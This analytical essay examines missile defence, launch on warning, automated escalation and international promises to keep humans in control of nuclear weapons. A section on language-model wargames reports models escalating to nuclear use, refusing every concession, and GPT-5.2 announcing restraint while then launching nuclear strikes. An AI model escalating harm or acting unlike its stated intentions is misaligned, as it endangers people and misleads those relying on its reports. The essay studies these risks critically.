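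| Warheads the opponent can intercept | Arrive after riding out the attack | Arrive after launch on warning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 4 to 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 350 | 7 to 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 310 | 31 to 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | – |

Each interception stops one warhead whether a state launches early or after absorbing a first strike, but that warhead is a far larger share of a retaliation the strike has already weakened. The better the opponent's defence, the more the state gains by launching early, even though the defence does not threaten missiles on the ground.

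The result depends on the defence having a fixed capacity. If it instead stopped 90 per cent of incoming warheads, however many there were, 10 would get through with a policy of riding out the attack and 40 with launch on warning, the same four-to-one ratio as with no defence. A real defence would probably fall between these two cases, though a large salvo would exhaust its interceptors.

Ten warheads might still be enough to deter an attack. The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead on a major city could kill a million people, so ten could kill ten million. But planners would not count on exactly ten. If the first strike destroyed 80 per cent of the warheads instead of 75, none would arrive, and if it destroyed 70 per cent, 30 would. A cautious government would prepare for the worse case, and new technology may make that case look more likely. According to Defense One's *Experts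 Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by RAND warned that better AI analysis of sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable. That fear could lead them to prepare for the worse case whether or not the analysis was any good.

The state has other ways to ensure that 100 warheads arrive after it rides out an attack. It could build 360 more, so that 190 of its 760 survived. It could also put more of its existing warheads on submarines or mobile launchers, so that nearly half survived. Both would take years and a lot of money. Launching on warning would deliver 310 with the existing arsenal and would need only sensors, software and a willingness to decide quickly or let a machine decide.

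RAND's method counts each arriving warhead as one unit of harm to the opponent. With no defence, the opponent suffers 100 if it strikes first and 400 if it waits and the state strikes, a ratio of 0.25. With the defence, the figures are 10 and 310, and the ratio falls to 0.03, so striking first looks much more attractive. If the state adopts launch on warning, the opponent suffers 310 either way and the ratio rises to 1, which the method rates as perfectly stable. But the method counts only the motives for a deliberate attack. It ignores the possibility that a faulty chip could cause the state to launch, with 310 warheads getting through the defence.

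### How Russia and China have responded

In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising. They objected to its weapons in space and complained that it ignored the connection between offensive and defensive arms shown in the table above. Later that month the Chinese foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon the programme. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded more mildly, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He warned that putting interceptors in space could undo the offer.

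The United States may not mean the same thing by "stability" as Russia and China do. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2013 that American officials mostly used "strategic stability" in its narrowest sense, the absence of incentives to strike first, though the Pentagon's 2010 nuclear review used "stable" and related words 49 times without defining them. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, advised the government in 2021 to agree on a meaning at home before discussing the subject with Moscow. Russia and China often use the phrase to cover the whole military balance. But their complaint that Golden Dome undermines stability holds even in the narrow sense if the defence can stop a large share of a retaliation weakened by a first strike.

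Their actions are harder to interpret, because most began before Golden Dome. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2018 Russia unveiled its weapons for getting past those defences. In October 2025 Russia announced tests of its nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon torpedo. These weapons don't need to be launched quickly. If 50 of the 100 surviving warheads in the example could avoid the defence altogether, at least 50 would arrive even if the state rode out the attack before launching.

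China's new silos and its early-warning counterstrike fit the launch-on-warning column much better. Chinese planners have worried about American missile defences for decades, but they also worry about American missiles, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much each worry contributed to these changes. The changes began before Golden Dome, though it may accelerate them.

### When a defence gives leaders time

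Supporters of missile defence argue that it can slow a crisis down. A president who learns that one missile is on its way, perhaps launched by accident or by a rebellious officer, has little time to decide what to do. A working defence would let the president wait to see whether the interceptors succeed.

A defence that could stop ten warheads would be enough for this and would hardly change the ratio in the example. The state with 400 warheads would deliver 90 after riding out an attack and 390 if it launched on warning. Launching on warning would therefore deliver 4.3 times as many warheads, compared with 4 times as many with no defence and 31 times as many with a defence that could stop 90. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that a nationwide defence on either side generally eroded first-strike stability, though they allowed that there might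 be a level at which it did not.

A missile defence that could stop only a small part of one country's arsenal might stop most of another's. A state with 50 warheads that lost three-quarters of them would have about 12 left, and a defence able to stop ten would leave it with two. If the United States builds a defence big enough to stop an accidental Russian salvo, it could also stop most of North Korea's retaliation and perhaps much of China's. American leaders would have more time to decide what to do in a crisis, but leaders in Pyongyang and Beijing would have less.

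A state can also defend its missiles instead of its cities, which helps both sides to wait. If the state in the example protected its silos well enough for half its warheads to survive, it would have 200 left, and 110 would get past the opponent's defence. Golden Dome is partly meant to protect silos, but interceptors in orbit protect cities too, so foreign planners can't treat them as harmless.

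In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published in Air Force Magazine in 1960, Schelling asked for strategic forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". A missile defence contributes to that only if neither side has to act quickly for its forces to survive. It also has to work well enough for leaders to trust it when a real missile is in the air. If they doubted it, they would again have only minutes to decide, while their opponent would still have to plan for a defence that worked.

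### Machines reacting to machines

So far, people on each side have chosen how fast their forces should react. With automatic systems on both sides, one machine could respond to another before anybody understood what had started the exchange. The following sequence is invented but uses timings from earlier sections. In it, a crisis is under way, the United States has put its orbiting interceptors in automatic mode, and China has automated launch on warning, which it is not known to have done in reality.

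| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | China launches a replacement satellite without announcing it |
| About 1 | The American system takes the rocket for an ICBM and fires dozens of interceptors |
| 1 to 3 | Chinese sensors detect many objects coming down from orbit, and the rocket disappears |
| 4 | Chinese software classifies this as the start of an attack and launches silo missiles |
| 5 | American satellites detect a real launch of many ICBMs |
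| 4 to 9 | The president gets the first call |

By the time of the call, the American warning teams are right to report an attack. The mistake happened at minute one, and finding it would require a long look at the records. The Chinese launch is the most doubtful step, because a careful designer would require radar evidence of warheads heading for Chinese targets before allowing a launch. But interceptors that missed could supply some of that evidence, since they would come down over China.

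The danger depends on the size of each reaction as well as its speed. An exchange dies away if each side responds with less force than it has just met, and escalates if each responds with more. Suppose each side answers with g times the force it has just met. After ten rounds, the force falls to about a tenth of the original if g is 0.8, and grows to about 58 times the original if g is 1.5. If each round takes a day, there is more than a week to make telephone calls and reconsider, but if each takes a minute, all ten fit within the time a president has to make one decision.

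James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, argues that machines that take over human judgement in such decisions will be "fundamentally destabilizing". This seems too strong, because designers can make a system respond with less than it received, for example by making a defence hold fire after its first few shots, while people under attack often respond with more. But a person can notice a few rounds into an exchange that something is wrong and choose to do nothing, whereas a machine will do so only if somebody has written a rule for it.

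### The flash crash of 2010

Writers who worry about automatic escalation often cite the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices, already down that day, fell another 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to the joint inquiry by the two American market regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its pace to trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' computers bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these computers traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

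The crash is good evidence that separate programs, each following a sensible rule, can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, faster than people can understand it. It also shows the value of a pause. The futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed.

The 2010 flash crash is much weaker evidence about nuclear forces than about financial markets. Trading programs react to one another thousands of times a minute through a shared price, while opposing missile forces rarely observe each other do anything dramatic. A nuclear exchange might become disastrous in only two or three steps, without resembling a market, but the crash is little help in estimating how likely those steps are. The causes of the crash are also disputed, since American prosecutors later charged a London trader, alleging that his fake orders had contributed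 to it.

The remedies would not work between two hostile armed forces either. The exchange could pause everybody at once because everybody traded there, and officials later cancelled the most absurd trades, but no authority could pause both forces or cancel their launches.

### Wargames with people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame that explored how automated forces would affect a crisis in East Asia between China, the United States and American allies. Players switched their systems to autonomous modes to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Unmanned forces also seemed to signal less commitment than manned ones, presumably because an enemy can destroy a drone without killing anyone.

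A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article on the game observes that people will now have to deter machines, and machines will have to deter people and each other. But a machine cannot be frightened, and a warning shot or an offer of talks will change what it does only if its designers included that signal in its criteria. Otherwise the opponent has to reach the machine's owner, who may have switched it on to show that they would not negotiate.

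This was one game, so it can show that such escalation is possible but not how often it would happen. Wong and colleagues asked for more games with other scenarios and suggested studying past cases in which autonomous systems had hit friendly or civilian targets. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test from early 2023, whose players had at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI and found no observable effect on their strategies. However, knowing that a rival uses a lot of AI is much less specific than knowing that it will launch without human approval.

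The largest experiment, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), concerned attacks on nuclear command systems. In it, 580 players in 115 teams played the same game at universities, military colleges and laboratories in several countries. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In the second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

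The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably cut the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Some had the weapon and learned that the neighbour had one too, and a control group was in neither situation.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
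|---|---|---|
| Has the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Has it and is vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Is vulnerable only | 28% | 0 |
| Neither | 28% | 0 |

The vulnerable teams did not strike first, although Schelling's idea of reciprocal fear suggests they would, before they lost the ability to strike. Among players on teams that were vulnerable but could not disable the enemy, about 60 per cent said in the first scenario that the danger had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so in the second. The teams that could disable the enemy were more dangerous. The numbers are small, since 21 per cent of a quarter of the teams is about six, but the pattern suggests that leaders may be more tempted by an advantage than frightened by a weakness. If so, a good missile defence might make a country bolder as well as calmer.

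Vulnerability had a slower effect. Some teams protected their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to machines. One team wrote that it would emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform the neighbour of this order.

That second rule is alarming because many other teams chose an attack that would have met its condition for launching nuclear weapons, had the two kinds of team faced each other. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used it against the neighbour's command system, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. More than 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon planned such an attack anyway. Many players said it was covert and less likely to escalate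 than bombing.

Each team played against a written scenario rather than an opponent, so the experiment measured opening choices, not escalation between two sides. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon far more effective than a real one would probably be against a command system with many backup links, because earlier studies had found that cyber attacks rarely changed how states behaved. Their results are better evidence of what people are tempted to do than of how often a war would follow.

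### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to produce text. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then secretly and simultaneously chose an action from a list running from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

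In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

One machine can be badly wrong about what another will do next, even with an accurate record of its past behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 did less than it announced for 18 turns, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the nineteenth. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets, which a random accident then turned into all-out war.

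The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Even millions of deaths carried no penalty in themselves. The percentage of games that included nuclear use also exaggerates how often the models chose nuclear weapons. Each game had about 31 choices, counting both sides, so if the models used nuclear weapons in only 10 per cent of choices, and each choice were independent, 96 per cent of games would still include at least one use (1 − 0.9³¹).

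*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the games' rule for accidents. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more violent, and could never become less violent. This happened 46 times. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two because of this rule and one because Gemini chose it. The two accidental wars ended the game at once, so neither side could explain what had happened. The criticism is fair if the aim is to learn what the models preferred. The rule is more useful as a picture of two automated forces, because an opponent who detects a launch can't tell whether anybody intended it. It is still incomplete, because a real fault may also stop a weapon from firing.

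In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games provide data about language models, not people. Models learn nuclear strategy from texts by writers such as Schelling and Kahn, who discussed threats at length and said much less about accepting defeat. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, to try to deter adversaries. This explanation is plausible but hard to test without knowing what the models were trained on.

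Later experiments produced very different numbers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to many variations of 151 scenarios. In crisis scenarios every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The models chose a threat or a strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States.

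Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one final move in a board game against an enemy who could not retaliate. Several launched almost every time. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. In another test, with the question in English, telling the model to reason in Japanese cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 per cent.

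All three studies included GPT-5.2, so it is possible to compare its behaviour across them.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | In 17% of games (tactical use) |
| Payne, deadline | In 100% of games (tactical use) |
| Touchent, defenceless enemy | In 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, multiple-choice crisis questions | In under 2% of answers |

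The figures count different things, but the differences are too large for that alone to explain. The same model appeared peaceful or aggressive depending on the rules, the deadline and the wording. None of these percentages can serve as an estimate of what it would do in a real crisis.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as encouraging. They repeated part of an earlier wargame in which one small model played eight countries over 14 days. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear use. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if a sentence or two can reduce a model's escalation this much, a different sentence, or a passing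 mention of a deadline, could greatly increase it.

### From a game to a command system

Payne, like Jensen and colleagues, is more concerned that language models will write the assessments and options officials read than that they will launch missiles, which nobody in these studies proposes. The most worrying finding for this advisory use is that models answer inconsistently. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, the answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option. Two officers could therefore ask one system the same question and brief the president differently, and an opponent would also struggle to predict the country's response.

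An automatic launch system of the kind Lowther and McGiffin propose would probably behave quite differently from a language model, so the experiments with language models are poor evidence about it. The system would follow a preset list and respond the same way every time, which would make it easier to test but also easier for an enemy to trigger. The games with human players are better evidence about the people who would decide whether to switch it on.

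To test directly whether two countries' automated systems could start a war between them, engineers would have to connect copies of both sets of launch rules and run thousands of simulated crises, including satellite launches, lost communications and faulty chips. Neither country could run this test because each keeps its own rules secret. The United States could test its system against a guess at the Russian or Chinese one, but the result would be only as reliable as its guess.

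## Promises and rules on human control

No government can test its automatic systems against a rival's real launch rules, so each relies partly on the other's promises. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have said in some form that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The wording of these promises differs, and it determines which automatic systems each would rule out.

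### The statements of 2022 and American law

In June 2022 the British Ministry of Defence promised, in a policy paper on AI, to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI in strategic systems. A month later Britain, France and the United States jointly promised the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. In October the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

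The word "informing" makes this much broader than a promise about the launch order, because satellites, warning centres and software that recommends a response all inform the president. But "involvement" is weaker than approval, since an officer who passed on a computer's assessment without checking it would still be involved.

It is unclear how far the American promise of human control still guides policy. Elbridge Colby has praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term, and that term's 2018 posture review contained no such promise. Admiral Correll later said that declaratory policy had not changed, but this did not settle the matter.

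Congress put a related principle into law in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. The act makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision carries no penalty and blocks no spending. A missile crew that turned its keys on an order composed by a machine would still meet the requirement for positive human action. A supporter of Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could therefore argue that the act allows it as long as crews stay in the silos, since the president would have made the decision in advance.

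In 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues introduced a bill that would have gone further by barring federal money for any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility and judgement in military AI generally. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

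### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this sentence in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. The promise covers only the decision, so a computer could still detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response. A leader could accept that recommendation within seconds without breaking the promise.

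In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an American interceptor destroyed a Chinese satellite launcher by mistake, such a channel might help more than any promise about launch authority, provided somebody understood the mistake in time to report it.

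Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his account, which remains the main evidence for the agreement.

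Neither government included the understanding on human control of military AI in the written statements they released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It mentions neither military decisions nor nuclear weapons, and it presents the point as Xi's proposal rather than as an agreement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would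 work or how anyone would monitor it, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The two halves of Bessent's sentence differ widely in scope. If people must be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and involvement means approving each shot, then Phalanx and Patriot's automatic mode would violate the rule. If the rule covers only "major" actions, it probably permits both, but nobody has defined "major". Washington might see firing an orbital interceptor at a rocket over China as a minor defensive act, but Beijing surely would not. The understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but the public knows of it mainly through one minister's summary of a private conversation.

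Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that day, and the three issued a short declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI or human control. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. Russia, which has Perimeter, has therefore joined none of the promises on human control described so far.

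### Resolution 80/23 and the states that opposed it

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allowed. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

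General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. Mexico, which proposed the text, told the other delegations that the resolution created no new process or mechanism and had no budgetary cost, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Even so, no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

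RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, describes the reasons states gave. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the issue among themselves before the General Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China abstained for a similar reason. Pakistan complained that the text did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they disclose.

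The Western objection has some merit, since better software could reduce false alarms. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland voted for the resolution but thought the text could have covered more fully how AI might lower the risk of nuclear war, and Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. But the resolution does not forbid AI in nuclear command. Its preamble also quotes the joint promise of 2022, attributing it only to Britain and France. That promise already covered the information leading to a decision, so the three Western governments were rejecting a demand very close to their own policy.

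RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The American vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general supports this interpretation. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a similar text in 2024, but that in 2025 its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over AI.

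Mexico had already softened the text to win over the nuclear-armed states. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the drafters had given up much of their ambition without gaining those states' support.

The General Assembly also put the subject on the agenda for its next session. In that session's disarmament debate, on 19 October 2026, India said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India had abstained the year before, which shows that a government can accept the principle without voting for a particular text. Like the 2024 understanding, India's statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that leads to it.

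### Defensive weapons under looser rules

American missile defence policy assumes that a machine may have to fire by itself. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them.

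The directive exempts several groups of weapons from this review. One group is systems that select and engage targets under an operator's supervision, for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". They must be defending a fixed installation with people in it, or the crewed ship or vehicle that carries the weapon, and their targets must be objects, not people. Phalanx and a Patriot battery guarding an air base against missiles both fit almost exactly, though the general requirement of human judgement still applies to them. The wording is less helpful for the cases in which Patriot killed people, because those people were inside aircraft, which are objects.

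Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would probably fall outside the exemption, because an interceptor that hits a rocket over North Korea is not defending an installation locally, even if the rocket is heading for one. The Pentagon would then have to review the system formally, and officials could use that review to decide who may switch it to automatic mode. The directive doesn't forbid such a weapon, and it lets the Pentagon waive the review for urgent military need.

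The Congressional Research Service still used the Pentagon's existing definition of autonomous weapons in 2026. But the Pentagon can revise its directives without asking Congress, and its priorities are moving towards more autonomy. According to Frudd, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

Governments have discussed an international rule on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Their draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. That definition would include Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode. The draft would ban weapons whose users cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the others, for example by limiting their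 targets, the area they cover and how long they operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed similar limits, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Existing missile defences could meet such limits fairly easily, because they fire at missiles, near what they defend, with a crew present. The limits on area would be harder for an orbital system to meet. A limit on time would favour Guetlein's plan to keep people in the loop in peacetime, because commanders would have to switch automatic mode off again.

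The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The treaty's review conference in November 2026 ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, but Russia's opposition had weakened it, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States agreed to hold more talks, but none firmly committed to restrict the weapons. Delegates therefore left the status of defensive systems open, though the most widely used ones were never the main obstacle to agreement. In 2025, 164 states had supported a General Assembly resolution encouraging the same talks, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

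### What the promises would forbid

The table applies each promise to three cases. In the first, software sorts the warning data and recommends a response to a leader. In the second, officers in a bunker order the launch after Perimeter's conditions are met. In the third, a president chooses responses in peacetime, and a machine later matches one to an attack and launches it. The answers are interpretations of short, vague texts, and a government's lawyers could dispute several of them.

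| Promise | Software warns and advises | Perimeter with its officers | President's preset choice, launched by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | Allowed if people stay involved | Doubtful, because crews do not launch the missiles | Forbidden |
| US defence act for 2025 | Allowed if safeguards stay intact | Probably allowed | Doubtful if crews still turn keys |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed |
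| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Allowed under human oversight | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 (Bessent's account) | Allowed if people stay involved | Allowed | Disputed |

Russia made none of these promises, so its column is hypothetical, but it shows how little the promises would require of Moscow, since a few officers following a checklist would satisfy most of them. Running the system in the automatic mode that Viktor Khalin described would probably break them all, although Russia could claim that the leader who switched it on had made the decision.

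An American president could make the same claim about a preset choice. Lowther and McGiffin's machine would carry out a human decision, made perhaps two years earlier by a person who knew nothing about the attack. Bessent's wording, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", would not clearly exclude it. To close the gap, a promise would have to specify when the person decides, for example by requiring someone to approve the particular launch after the warning has arrived.

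Promises about AI can also leave out other kinds of automation, depending on how AI is defined. RSIS defines AI in nuclear command as systems trained on large datasets, as opposed to those that follow pre-programmed rules. By that definition, neither the sensors and logic of the 1980s Perimeter system nor a list of preset responses contains AI. The General Assembly's main demand avoids this problem by covering all nuclear command systems, but its request for published policies applies only to systems that include AI. North Korea's law of automatic retaliation could also fall outside a promise about AI if officers or simple electronics carried it out.

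None of the promises sets a minimum time for a person to decide or requires that the person have independent evidence. A president with seven minutes, one recommended option and no way to check the warning would satisfy every promise in the table. Predelegating launch authority to a subordinate would too, because the subordinate is human. The promises mostly prevent states from removing people altogether, which few governments say they want to do, and have much less effect on how well those people decide.

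Governments are most interested in using AI for the functions that the promises restrict least. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. In that comparison, American, Chinese and Russian writers all discuss AI for early warning, decision support and targeting, and some Russian sources also mention planning retaliation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless states define which decisions must stay with people. Automation bias makes that plausible, and a rule that requires human control only over the final order would not prevent it.

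### Whether an outsider could check

Inspectors under New START could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a missile. Human control of a launch decision is much harder to verify, because the same computer can run with or without an operator, and somebody could change the setting as soon as the inspectors left. States are also unlikely to let a rival examine their launch software.

Visiting a rival's command post would reveal little about whether it has a hidden automatic mode. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it does. Inspectors would always find officers at their desks if there were no automatic mode, and perhaps 95 per cent of the time if there were one. By Bayes' rule, finding them there lowers the suspicion from 20 per cent to about 19. Ten such visits, if each gave an independent chance of discovery, would lower it to about 13. By comparison, if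 inspectors looking for extra warheads had an even chance of finding them on each visit, four visits that found none would reduce a 20 per cent suspicion to under 2 per cent.

Spying and leaks can help, but they reveal what has been built more easily than the procedures for using it, as the Russian procurement documents about the bunker in the Urals showed.

States could verify some narrower things. They could demonstrate to each other that a launch requires two people to turn keys, or compare written procedures. They could also keep sealed records of who approved what in an exercise and open a sample later. These measures would show that a human step exists, but not that it can't be bypassed. Soviet command rockets, for example, were designed to bypass the silo crews.

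A state may also prefer to keep its enemies uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that claiming to have an automatic system might deter an enemy who only half believes it, and a convincing inspection would remove that advantage.

### A binding rule or informal commitments

Supporters of a binding rule can point out that a treaty would outlast a president, whereas informal promises change with governments. A treaty would also give officers and engineers a legal reason to refuse an order to remove human approval, and force states to define their terms. The main objection is that some states would cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and went on to run a vast secret biological weapons programme.

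The comparison with germ weapons is weaker than it looks, because a secret automatic launcher is less useful to its owner than a secret germ weapon. The launcher cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, and announcing it would reveal the breach. It would still reassure leaders who feared decapitation, as Perimeter was meant to, and a state could keep the software ready and announce it in a crisis. But a ban would at least stop states from openly threatening automatic launch unless they were willing to break the treaty in public. Schwartz and Horowitz tested that kind of open threat on British voters and MPs.

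Informal promises are quicker to make than treaties. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the six nuclear-armed states that voted against a non-binding resolution are very unlikely to sign a binding version soon. Informal promises can also be useful without verification. In the earlier example, knowing that the opponent had an error-prone automatic launcher made an alarm about 99 per cent likely to be real, just enough to justify firing. If the opponent's promise halved the probability the president gave to the launcher's existence, the chance that the alarm was real would fall to about 98 per cent, and the president should wait. The margin is thin and the numbers are invented, but they show that a promise can matter without being fully believed.

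An unverified promise can also do harm by making a government careless. A president who fully trusted the 2024 understanding might see no need to ask how Chinese software combines readings from different sensors, which the understanding does not cover.

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on accidental nuclear war is a precedent for a middle course. It provides for no inspections and has no expiry date. Each country agreed to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches, and to notify the other of certain missile launches and of unexplained objects on its warning systems that could create a risk of war. The duty to notify has the advantage that each side can see whether the other has kept it. A similar agreement that included China and covered space launches would leave automatic systems with fewer unexpected events to interpret.

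Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for turning the broad principle into operational safeguards. For a launch decision, these could include a person who approves the particular strike, sensor data that reach that person without passing through the software making the recommendation, and a rule that a lost connection never counts as consent. For interceptors, they could include limits on where and how long automatic mode may run. Governments could adopt such rules at home and publish them, as the General Assembly asked, without waiting for a treaty.

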